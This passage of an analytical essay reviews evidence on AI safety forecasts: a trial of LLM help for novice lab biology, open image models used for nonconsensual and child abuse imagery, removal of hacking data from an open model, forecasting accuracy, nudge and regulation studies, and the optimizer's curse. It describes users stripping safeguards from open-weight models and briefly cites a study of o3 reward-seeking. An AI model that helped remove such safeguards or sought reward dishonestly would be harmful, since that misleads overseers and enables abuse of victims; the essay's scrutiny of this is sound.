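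The largest such study began on the last day of that conference. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

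| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept human cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, although forecasters and specialists had expected one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast among 77 of them was 27% with models and 12% without.

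So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. People with models also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

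Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Those with access to models thought less of them by the end than in the second week, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out. Using the models more did not predict success in growing cells.

The effect may have been small because beginners lacked the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires, in which case better models may not help them much. But if beginners failed because the models gave bad advice, the protection will disappear as the advice improves.

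Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation in the participants' notebooks and chats. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of those (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, and clumsy laboratory work explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggests.

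The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. The more important finding is that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Rodriguez and colleagues work at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where several of Gopal's co-authors also worked, so they have an interest in the danger being real. But their recount uses the participants' own records, and others could check it.

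Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor defence anyway, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides mixed evidence for this claim. More than half of the beginners without models managed to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard, but more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

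The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Beginners with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, which suggests the beginners were not using them as well as they could have.

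This weakens the reassuring part of Peppin and colleagues' review, which found no significant benefit even for information and planning. The results aren't directly comparable, because the older studies scored attack plans and the new one scored answers to problems. Still, the case for low risk now depends much more on the difficulty of laboratory work, and the notebooks suggest that bad advice caused part of that difficulty.

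None of these studies compared open models with closed ones, so none measured the marginal risk of releasing weights. The laboratory trial comes closest, because a closed model with its filters off is roughly equivalent to an equally capable open model stripped of its safeguards. If open models trail in biology by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, then by March 2026 anyone could download a model about as helpful as those the participants used. By the trial's estimate, that help was modest. With the same delay, open models would match the improved models of 2026 during 2027.

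### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest harm from open weights has come from image generators, which neither side made central to its case. Kapoor and colleagues reported in early 2024 that people had used open models to make vast amounts of sexual imagery of real people without their consent. Someone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune an open model to produce images of them, and once the fine-tuned model is online, others can use it without any skill. Developers of closed image generators can block such requests, but users of open ones can easily get around any blocks.

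Monitoring bodies found the same problem with images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed, looked at one dark-web forum in 2023 and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody would detect them. It confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery in 51 reports in 2023 and 245 in 2024.

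Those counts understate the problem, since the charity sees only what people report or its analysts find. Part of the rise may also reflect greater awareness, and the counts do not separate open models from closed ones. But the way open models contribute to this harm is much better documented than it is for biological weapons. The models run on ordinary laptops, users can remove the safeguards, there are identified victims, and older tools such as Photoshop required far more skill.

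The people who warned about releasing image generators were right that users would remove safeguards and that harm would follow. Mozilla's signatories had conceded that people might abuse open models, but they had also written that proprietary technology has the same weakness. That claim is hard to defend for this kind of harm. Withholding future image generators would help little, because existing ones are already good enough for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the versions tuned for abuse and the sites that distribute them.

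### Cyberattacks

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They helpfully stated this assumption, so readers can tell when the rating no longer holds. Defenders did get the best tool first in 2026, when Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with them, but an advantage that depends on closed models lasts only until an open model catches up.

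The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different safeguard with its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

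Moonshot's removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still improved by 48 points on its predecessor. The removal reduced the possible gain by only about a sixth. For deciding whether to worry, the gain over the predecessor is more relevant than the doubled failure rate, because attackers care about what the new model can do that the old one could not.

The result also shows the method's limits. Much of what makes a model good at hacking is probably general coding skill, as it was for Mythos Preview, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the product. But missing knowledge should be harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, because somebody has to collect the material and train the model on it. Gopal and colleagues considered only safeguards that fine-tuning strips away, so this approach could become a partial exception to their forecast, depending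 on how hard it is to restore the knowledge. The weights have been public only since 4 November, and there is no evidence yet on whether removing the knowledge reduced attacks.

### Safety research and scrutiny

Open weights have helped safety researchers, as Mozilla's signatories expected. For their warning, Gopal and colleagues studied a model with its safeguards removed, which they could not have done so cheaply if Meta had not published the weights. Kapoor and colleagues list other work that needs the weights, including research into how models work internally. They also note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on them.

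Open weights let people repeat research without asking the developer's permission. The original study of reward-seeking needed copies of o3 that only OpenAI could supply, but someone on a training course could repeat it on Olmo 3. Closed developers can support serious research too, as they did when they switched off their filters for the laboratory trial. But they choose who gets that access, and they may not give it to a student with an awkward question.

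Researchers often need more than a model's weights. To find out where its biases come from, for example, they also need its training data, which many developers of open models keep private.

The forecast that openness would enable independent research was correct. The larger claim, that scrutiny makes the technology safer, also depends on the flaws being fixed in the models people use. When somebody finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can patch it, and users want the patch because the flaw threatens them. A flaw in a model's safeguards mostly threatens other people, so even if the developer fixes it in the next version, anyone who wants to misuse the old one will keep it. Published findings can still improve future models, both open and closed, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

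### Who leads in open models

Zuckerberg forecast that Llama would become the most advanced model in 2025, but it did not. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which publishes the weights of its best systems. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

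The best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones. AISI's estimate of this lag for hacking happens to match the delay that Shevlane calculated for GPT-2. Withholding a model still allows some time to prepare, but it could prevent access permanently only if every capable developer in every country also withheld theirs.

Releasing weights has spread power to some extent. A small company or a university can run and adapt a model less than a year behind the best without anyone's permission. But building one is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the chips to train the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in early 2024, and they did not expect open models to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make the chips. Moonshot's rise shows that newcomers can compete, though three American companies still lead the field.

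Zuckerberg's forecast about democratic countries was at best partly right. American companies are still ahead, as he hoped, but they got there with closed models rather than through the openness he was counting on, and China leads in open models. American companies might be further ahead if Meta had never released Llama, or a stronger American commitment to openness might have kept Chinese models from taking the lead in open models, but neither outcome can be observed.

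### What could settle the biological forecast

The most serious forecast in this dispute is that releasing weights will give many people access to pandemic viruses, and it cannot be checked yet. Gopal and colleagues tied it to "sufficiently capable" models and gave no date, so a few years without an attack would not refute it. Expert estimates of how much withholding weights would reduce the risk are just as hard to check.

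Repeating the laboratory trial would be more informative than waiting for a disaster. The people surveyed by Parry and colleagues, after seeing the first results, gave a median forecast that 7% of beginners with models would finish the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. If a trial with current models found 25%, the reassurance from 2025 would be out of date. Better advice would look much less important than practice if the trial found 5% again.

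GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months and starting to pilot studies of experts, who may need less help to become dangerous. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects outside the trial setting. To measure the effect of releasing weights, the next trial would need a third group that uses the best open model with its safeguards removed, in addition to one group that uses a closed model with its normal safeguards and another that has only the internet. The difference in results between the open-model and closed-model groups would be a direct estimate of what the release adds, at least for beginners.

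## How accurate such forecasts are when they are tested directly

Looking back at a few well-known measures is a weak test of forecasting, because people remember dramatic cases, such as the GPT-2 release or Anthropic's promise to pause, better than dull ones, and whoever grades an old forecast already knows the outcome. Some researchers avoid both problems by collecting forecasts before the results exist and then scoring them all.

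In AI, most forecasts scored this way are about events, such as whether a model will reach a certain test score by December. Forecasts of a measure's effects are harder to score, because the scorer also has to work out what would have happened without the measure. Skill at forecasting events doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting effects. A person who correctly predicts that a government will pass a law in March may have no idea whether the law will reduce accidents. The best evidence on effect forecasts comes from other fields, where researchers have run experiments with comparison groups or later checked official estimates.

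### Events in AI

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI's analysis, most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among proponents of AI safety measures, so the respondents' accuracy is somewhat relevant here.

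On each question, 35% to 39% of those who answered also gave a usable 80% range, meaning one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the outcome.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
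| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

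(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% to 73% after publishing, and the share of ranges may reflect the older figure.)

Across the five AI tests, about 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the share that should have. For revenue and public concern together, only 65% did, so the forecasters were overconfident about those two.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue rate as $4.7 billion, so the median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have given $21.8 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual result. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was closer to 4.8 times.

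The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Any forecast of a company's own ratings can become unscorable in this way. The ratings are also the company's judgement of what a model could do rather than a count of harms.

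A longer record comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the writers grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their breakdown by topic covers the editions up to 2024. (It adds up to 57 predictions, although they had graded 59 by then.)

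| Topic | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety, biology and media (three predictions each) | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |

The writers conclude they predict technology and the companies building it better than they predict dealmakers and governments. Their scores support this for investment but only weakly for governments. If a partial hit counts as half, policy and geopolitics together score 55%, compared with 67% for research and industry. One changed verdict would move the safety score by a third. The writers also grade their own predictions, and they give no probabilities, which makes it hard to tell a bold prediction from a safe one.

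They were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

AI forecasters do not always expect things too soon. Levermore tested this by shifting all the dates in the 2016 survey of AI experts. Making the forecasts 1.5 times later worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.26, and making them 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.27. The experts had expected nine of the tasks to be feasible by the time of his test, and he counted ten.

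### Biological risk and the value of safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked directly about the effect of AI safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked how likely it was that human action would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

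The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen things that language models might become able to do, and asked how each would change that estimate. If a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments by early 2026, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The question about safeguards started from a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce living influenza virus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if the leading models were required to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and companies that make synthetic DNA were required to check their customers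 and screen orders for anything suspicious. The experts expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

Most participants in the study thought that models would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists for comparison, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. Models had probably also reached a second of the study's thirteen abilities, which was answering long questions about biological threats.

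The forecast about safeguards has not been scored and may never be. It applies only if AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza and governments adopt both sets of rules. The second condition looks unlikely, since the American government chose in 2024 not to restrict open weights and Chinese companies now publish the best open models. Even if both conditions held, a year without an epidemic would be almost no evidence of whether the forecast was accurate, because an epidemic is very unlikely at either level of risk.

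Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a related exercise with the Future of Life Institute to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from AI. The scenarios describe the world in 2030, so those forecasts also can't be checked for years.

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may overstate how much this one ability would add to the risk. Experts who learned in early 2026 that AI had matched top virologists would also have learned that AI in general was advancing faster than expected, and might have raised their estimates for that reason.

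A later survey gives some reason to doubt that people follow their own conditional forecasts. Once o3 had matched the virologists, anyone who had given the median answers should have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues then asked 77 people a very similar question, the median was still 0.3%. These were different people, 30 of them superforecasters, and they may have been less worried in general. It may also be that people find an ability less alarming once it exists and nothing terrible has happened. If so, experts who tell a government today which future results would justify strict safeguards may give a different answer when those results arrive.

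### A scored forecast of an effect

Parry and colleagues also collected one of the few scored forecasts of an effect in AI. Their participants predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial that compared beginners with and without access to language models. Forecasting a safety measure's effect also means predicting how much an outcome will differ between a group that gets something and a group that doesn't, though access to a chatbot is not itself a safety measure.

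| Share finishing the three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

Every group expected models to help more than they did. The trial was small, but even the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points looks too high, because a rough 95% range for the true gap is about −9 to +6 points.

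Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. That is true of their forecasts of the two success rates, where the virologists badly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is to learn. But the virologists' median forecasts of the gap between the two rates, which is the effect of the models, were only slightly less accurate than the superforecasters'. The differences between the groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant.

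After seeing the results, 65 of the participants answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also said what their estimate would be if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%.

The errors in biology therefore ran in opposite directions. Experts expected models to take much longer to do well on a virology test than they did, and forecasters expected models to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. A proponent who is surprised by how quickly test scores rise might conclude that everyone underestimates AI, and then overestimate its practical effects. But people do not always overestimate what AI will do outside a test, since their revenue forecasts were too low.

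### Nudges in journals and in government offices

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a well-timed reminder, that leaves people's options and their costs nearly the same. Encouraging results from academic trials led governments to set up teams to use nudges. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two of the largest such teams in the United States. They compared the 126 that met their criteria, which covered 23 million people, with 26 similar trials from academic journals.

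The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting a vaccination, by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in government. The government nudges still worked and cost almost nothing, but their effect was about a sixth of what a reader of the journals would have expected.

The final version of the study attributes about 70% of this difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials. The median journal trial had 484 people in each group that received a nudge, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points reliably. In a trial of that size, a result must be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the trial can reach significance only if chance inflates its estimate to at least three times the true effect. An earlier version of the study estimated that researchers wrote up and published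 only about one in ten of the trials that found no significant effect. The government teams recorded every trial, and their median group had about 10,000 people.

Most of the remaining difference came from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often spoke to people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent emails and letters.

Before releasing the results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 academics, officials and others to predict them. Their working paper of 2020 gives the answers.

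| Forecaster | Number | Median forecast for government nudges, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 86 | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 |
| Staff of nudge teams | 28 | 1.95 |
| Everyone | 237 | 4.0 |
| Result | | 1.4 |

The typical forecast was almost three times too high. The nudge teams' staff were far more accurate, although they had no overall figures to consult. Their forecast of 1.95 points was still about 40% above the result, which is outside the 25% margin that Harrington and colleagues used for regulators but within the study's statistical error. The same staff forecast an average effect of 3.3 points for trials published in academic journals, which was much too low. Each group seems to have assumed that other people's trials were like the ones it knew.

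Each participant also saw details of three of 14 nudges and predicted how well each would work. These forecasts had only a weak positive correlation with the actual effects, and it was not statistically significant. With so few nudges, the result can't show whether people can pick the best one in advance.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) suggests that people can predict the results of social science studies to some extent. It analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, collected on a website where social scientists post studies before the results are known. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than others. Expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended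 to be less accurate. The paper recommends scaling forecasts down and giving more weight to forecasters with good track records.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the measure. A new filter or training method is fairly similar to a nudge, because a company can give it to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. As with nudges, the early evidence tends to come from small tests by people who want the measure to work. The human-feedback studies partly fit this pattern, although InstructGPT's high ratings held up with a separate group of judges. A law that takes effect for every company on the same day is much less like a nudge.

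Selective publication may also work differently in AI safety. Nudge researchers advance their careers by finding interventions that succeed, but AI safety researchers can do just as well by showing that a safeguard fails or a model misbehaves. If journals and readers prefer alarming results, the published record could make some measures look worse than they are. The nudge evidence is a reason to be suspicious of a striking first result in either direction, but it gives no particular reason to expect the same factor of six in AI.

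### What regulators expected of their rules

Researchers could also check regulators' forecasts, because a presidential order required American agencies to estimate the cost of every major rule in advance. Harrington and colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American, in the final version of their study, from 2000. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

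Sometimes the agencies failed to foresee how people would adapt. By one estimate, a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took precautions and only three had to be destroyed. Cost estimates were especially likely to be too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which reward companies for finding cheap solutions.

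Other rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less. In the working version of their study, Harrington and colleagues also checked how much pollution or workplace exposure 25 rules removed. The agencies' forecasts of these reductions were about right for ten rules, too high for nine, too low for four and unclear for two. A rule on coke ovens in the steel industry cost far less than expected, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. For vehicle inspections, the government slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions.

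A later set of reviews by Resources for the Future, the research organisation where Harrington and colleagues worked, also looked at benefits. These matter more than costs for judging proponents, because they show whether a rule achieved what its supporters had promised. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regulators overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%, underestimated those of 6 and were fairly accurate on 6.

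Cato concludes that regulators "generally bungle their estimates". They were often wrong, but the evidence that they tend to overestimate benefits is weaker than the evidence about costs. If each error were equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ten to six about 45% of the time. The rules are also not a random sample, because Harrington and colleagues could include only those that somebody had studied afterwards. Economists like to study rules with economic incentives, which made up eight of the 25.

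Two causes of error also apply to AI. Agencies misjudged the starting point, for instance by overestimating how many workers a cotton dust rule would affect, and they assumed more compliance than they got. It is similarly hard to predict how many models an AI law will cover and whether companies will follow it. The scores for the White House commitments suggest that assuming full compliance with an AI law would be a mistake.

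The numbers apply less well to AI rules. The agencies estimated tons of pollution and dollars per plant, using a long record of similar rules. No government published a comparable estimate of how much risk a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would remove, so there is no figure to compare with the outcome. The record on costs gives some reason to doubt high early estimates of what AI rules will cost companies. But low costs can also mean that companies did little, so anyone who cites them as a success should check what the companies did.

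### How policymakers take in new evidence

A bad initial forecast does less damage if the people in charge correct it when results arrive. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people do this, with about 400 participants, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid organisation staff.

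Participants imagined a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to its possible effects on enrolment, saw two invented study results, and then assigned the probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected, and how precise they appeared.

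The standard rule for combining an old estimate with new evidence is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

The weight k given to the evidence is s² / (s² + e²), where s and e are the standard deviations of the old estimate and the evidence. Suppose somebody expects an effect of 6 points and a study finds 2. If the two are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the new estimate is 4. If the old estimate's standard deviation is half the study's, k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 5.2.

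Policymakers initially had higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Their expectations were close to the results of 36 real studies of cash payments, which averaged 4.4 points. The researchers may have been too pessimistic, or the results of the real studies may be exaggerated, as they were in the journal trials of nudges. Although the policymakers' expectations together covered the range of real results, each policymaker was too certain that the effect would fall in a particular part of it.

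All three groups gave more weight to good news than to bad. In the researchers' broader comparison, k was about 0.17 higher when the results beat expectations, so a surprise of 2 points moved people about a third of a point further if it was good news. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers excluded answers with k below 0 or above 1. People also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, though the evidence for this was weaker. They did better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a margin of error.

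Vivalt and Coville estimated how these habits would affect a typical person who reads six studies of one programme. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide, whereas the standard rule gives 4.1 points and a range 3.2 points wide. The estimate would be about 9% too high, which is small compared with the error in the nudge forecasts, but the range would be nearly a third too narrow. In their simulations, the biases persisted even as the number of studies approached 50.

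The six studies are the least realistic part of the experiment when it is applied to AI. Project Glasswing has one careful study with a comparison group, and compute thresholds have none that measures their effect on harm. With so little evidence, a policymaker's view of an AI measure will mostly reflect their first expectation, and a 9% error in reading later studies hardly matters. Encouragingly, the policymakers appear to have changed their views more than the researchers did when they saw new results, although their certainty should have made them change less. But the programme was imaginary, and policymakers may not respond the same way to evidence about a measure they have defended in public.

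## Why forecasts about adopted measures could err in one direction

Forecasts can be too optimistic before any results exist. People predicted that government nudges would have almost three times the effect they did, and RLHF work took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had scheduled. If AI safety measures usually fall short of proponents' forecasts too, governments should discount those forecasts. How much to discount them depends on why they are too high.

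### The winner's curse

Even unbiased forecasters will tend to overestimate the effects of the measures that a government adopts. A forecast combines a measure's true effect with some error, so choosing the measures with the highest forecasts favours those whose errors happened to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

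Suppose a government considers a large number of measures. Their true effects average 0 on some scale of harm prevented, with a spread (standard deviation) of 10, so some help and others do damage. The forecasts are right on average, but their errors also have a spread of 10. The government adopts every measure with a forecast above 10. If effects and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the result takes three steps:

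1. The squares of independent spreads add up, so the forecasts have a spread of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.
2. The cut-off of 10 is 0.71 spreads above the average. About 24% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, and the curve's height there is 0.311. The average forecast among adopted measures is 14.1 × 0.311 / 0.24, or about 18.3.
3. True effects and errors have the same average and the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to a high forecast. The average true effect is half of 18.3, or about 9.2.

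The adopted measures achieve half of what the forecasters expected, and about 88% of them do worse than forecast. The forecasts are still unbiased overall, because the forecasters are too pessimistic about the rejected measures, which have an average forecast of −5.8 but would have had an average effect of −2.9. This pessimism goes unnoticed because nobody tries the rejected measures.

The disappointment grows as forecasts become less reliable:

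| Spread of forecasting errors | Share of measures adopted | Average forecast of those adopted | Their average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 16.1 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 33% | 24.7 | 4.9 |

In another simple case, someone picks the option with the highest estimate from three whose true values are all zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is better, but the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are 1 apart.

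The remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the average for similar measures, using the weight k from the updating rule in the previous section. In the first example k is 0.5, which turns a forecast of 18.3 into 9.2. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction of this kind for A/B tests, the randomised trials companies use to compare versions of a product. A company with thousands of past trials can estimate both spreads. Nobody can estimate them for AI laws, because there have been few such laws and hardly any came with a numerical forecast.

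The lack of numbers also makes the winner's curse a poor fit for most AI measures. OpenAI did not pick staged release from a ranked list of options, and no government explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. But a similar selection may happen among people. If three people independently assess a worthless measure, the most enthusiastic will overestimate it by 0.85 on average, just as with one person assessing three worthless options. That person is also the most likely to campaign for the measure. Proponents as a group could therefore be too hopeful even if each reasoned without bias.

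### Optimism and deliberate overstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has two other explanations. People may honestly underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Or they may know better and give false figures to win approval, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of the transport projects in its data cost more than the budget at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun was 28%. Benefits also fall short of forecasts. Saïd Business School's summary of a study of 2,062 public investments reports that planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%.

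The paper was a reply to two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who blamed overruns mainly on complexity and on changes to projects after approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that planners know to expect both and still allow too little for them. They also argued that honest mistakes would make estimates too low about as often as too high, but the planners' errors were overwhelmingly on the low side.

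That second argument is weaker than it looks, because governments build the projects that look affordable, and the winner's curse could then produce lopsided errors without any bias among the planners. In the example above, 88% of adopted measures fell short of their forecasts, close to the 86% of projects that ran over budget. The two figures are close only because of the numbers chosen for the example, but the example still shows that the frequency of overruns can't establish their cause.

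The interviews are better evidence. One planner told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly raised his passenger forecasts and cut his cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. More than a decade later, other planners told Flyvbjerg's team that they had known budgets were too low but found it hard to tell politicians. Deliberate distortion and honest optimism can occur in the same project, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues call them "complementary rather than alternative explanations".

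Forecasts for finished projects do not all err in the same direction. Flyvbjerg (2007), in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, reported that rail traffic averaged 51.4% below forecast, while road forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. The roads had also been approved, so approval does not always bias forecasts in one direction. The errors of the American regulators in the previous section are even harder to explain, because the regulators more often overestimated what their own rules would cost. An agency trying to sell its rules would underestimate their costs, and the winner's curse would also produce underestimates.

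No comparable interviews exist for the AI measures covered so far. Proponents had motives to overstate, since companies want customers and campaigners want laws, but that doesn't show that they did. Comparing public forecasts with private ones from the same time could help reveal strategic misrepresentation, which should make the public forecast rosier than the private one, whereas honest optimism should affect both. Christiano's schedule was for his own work, and he had no obvious reason to deceive himself, so his error looks more like the planning fallacy.

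### Two dated targets for interpretability

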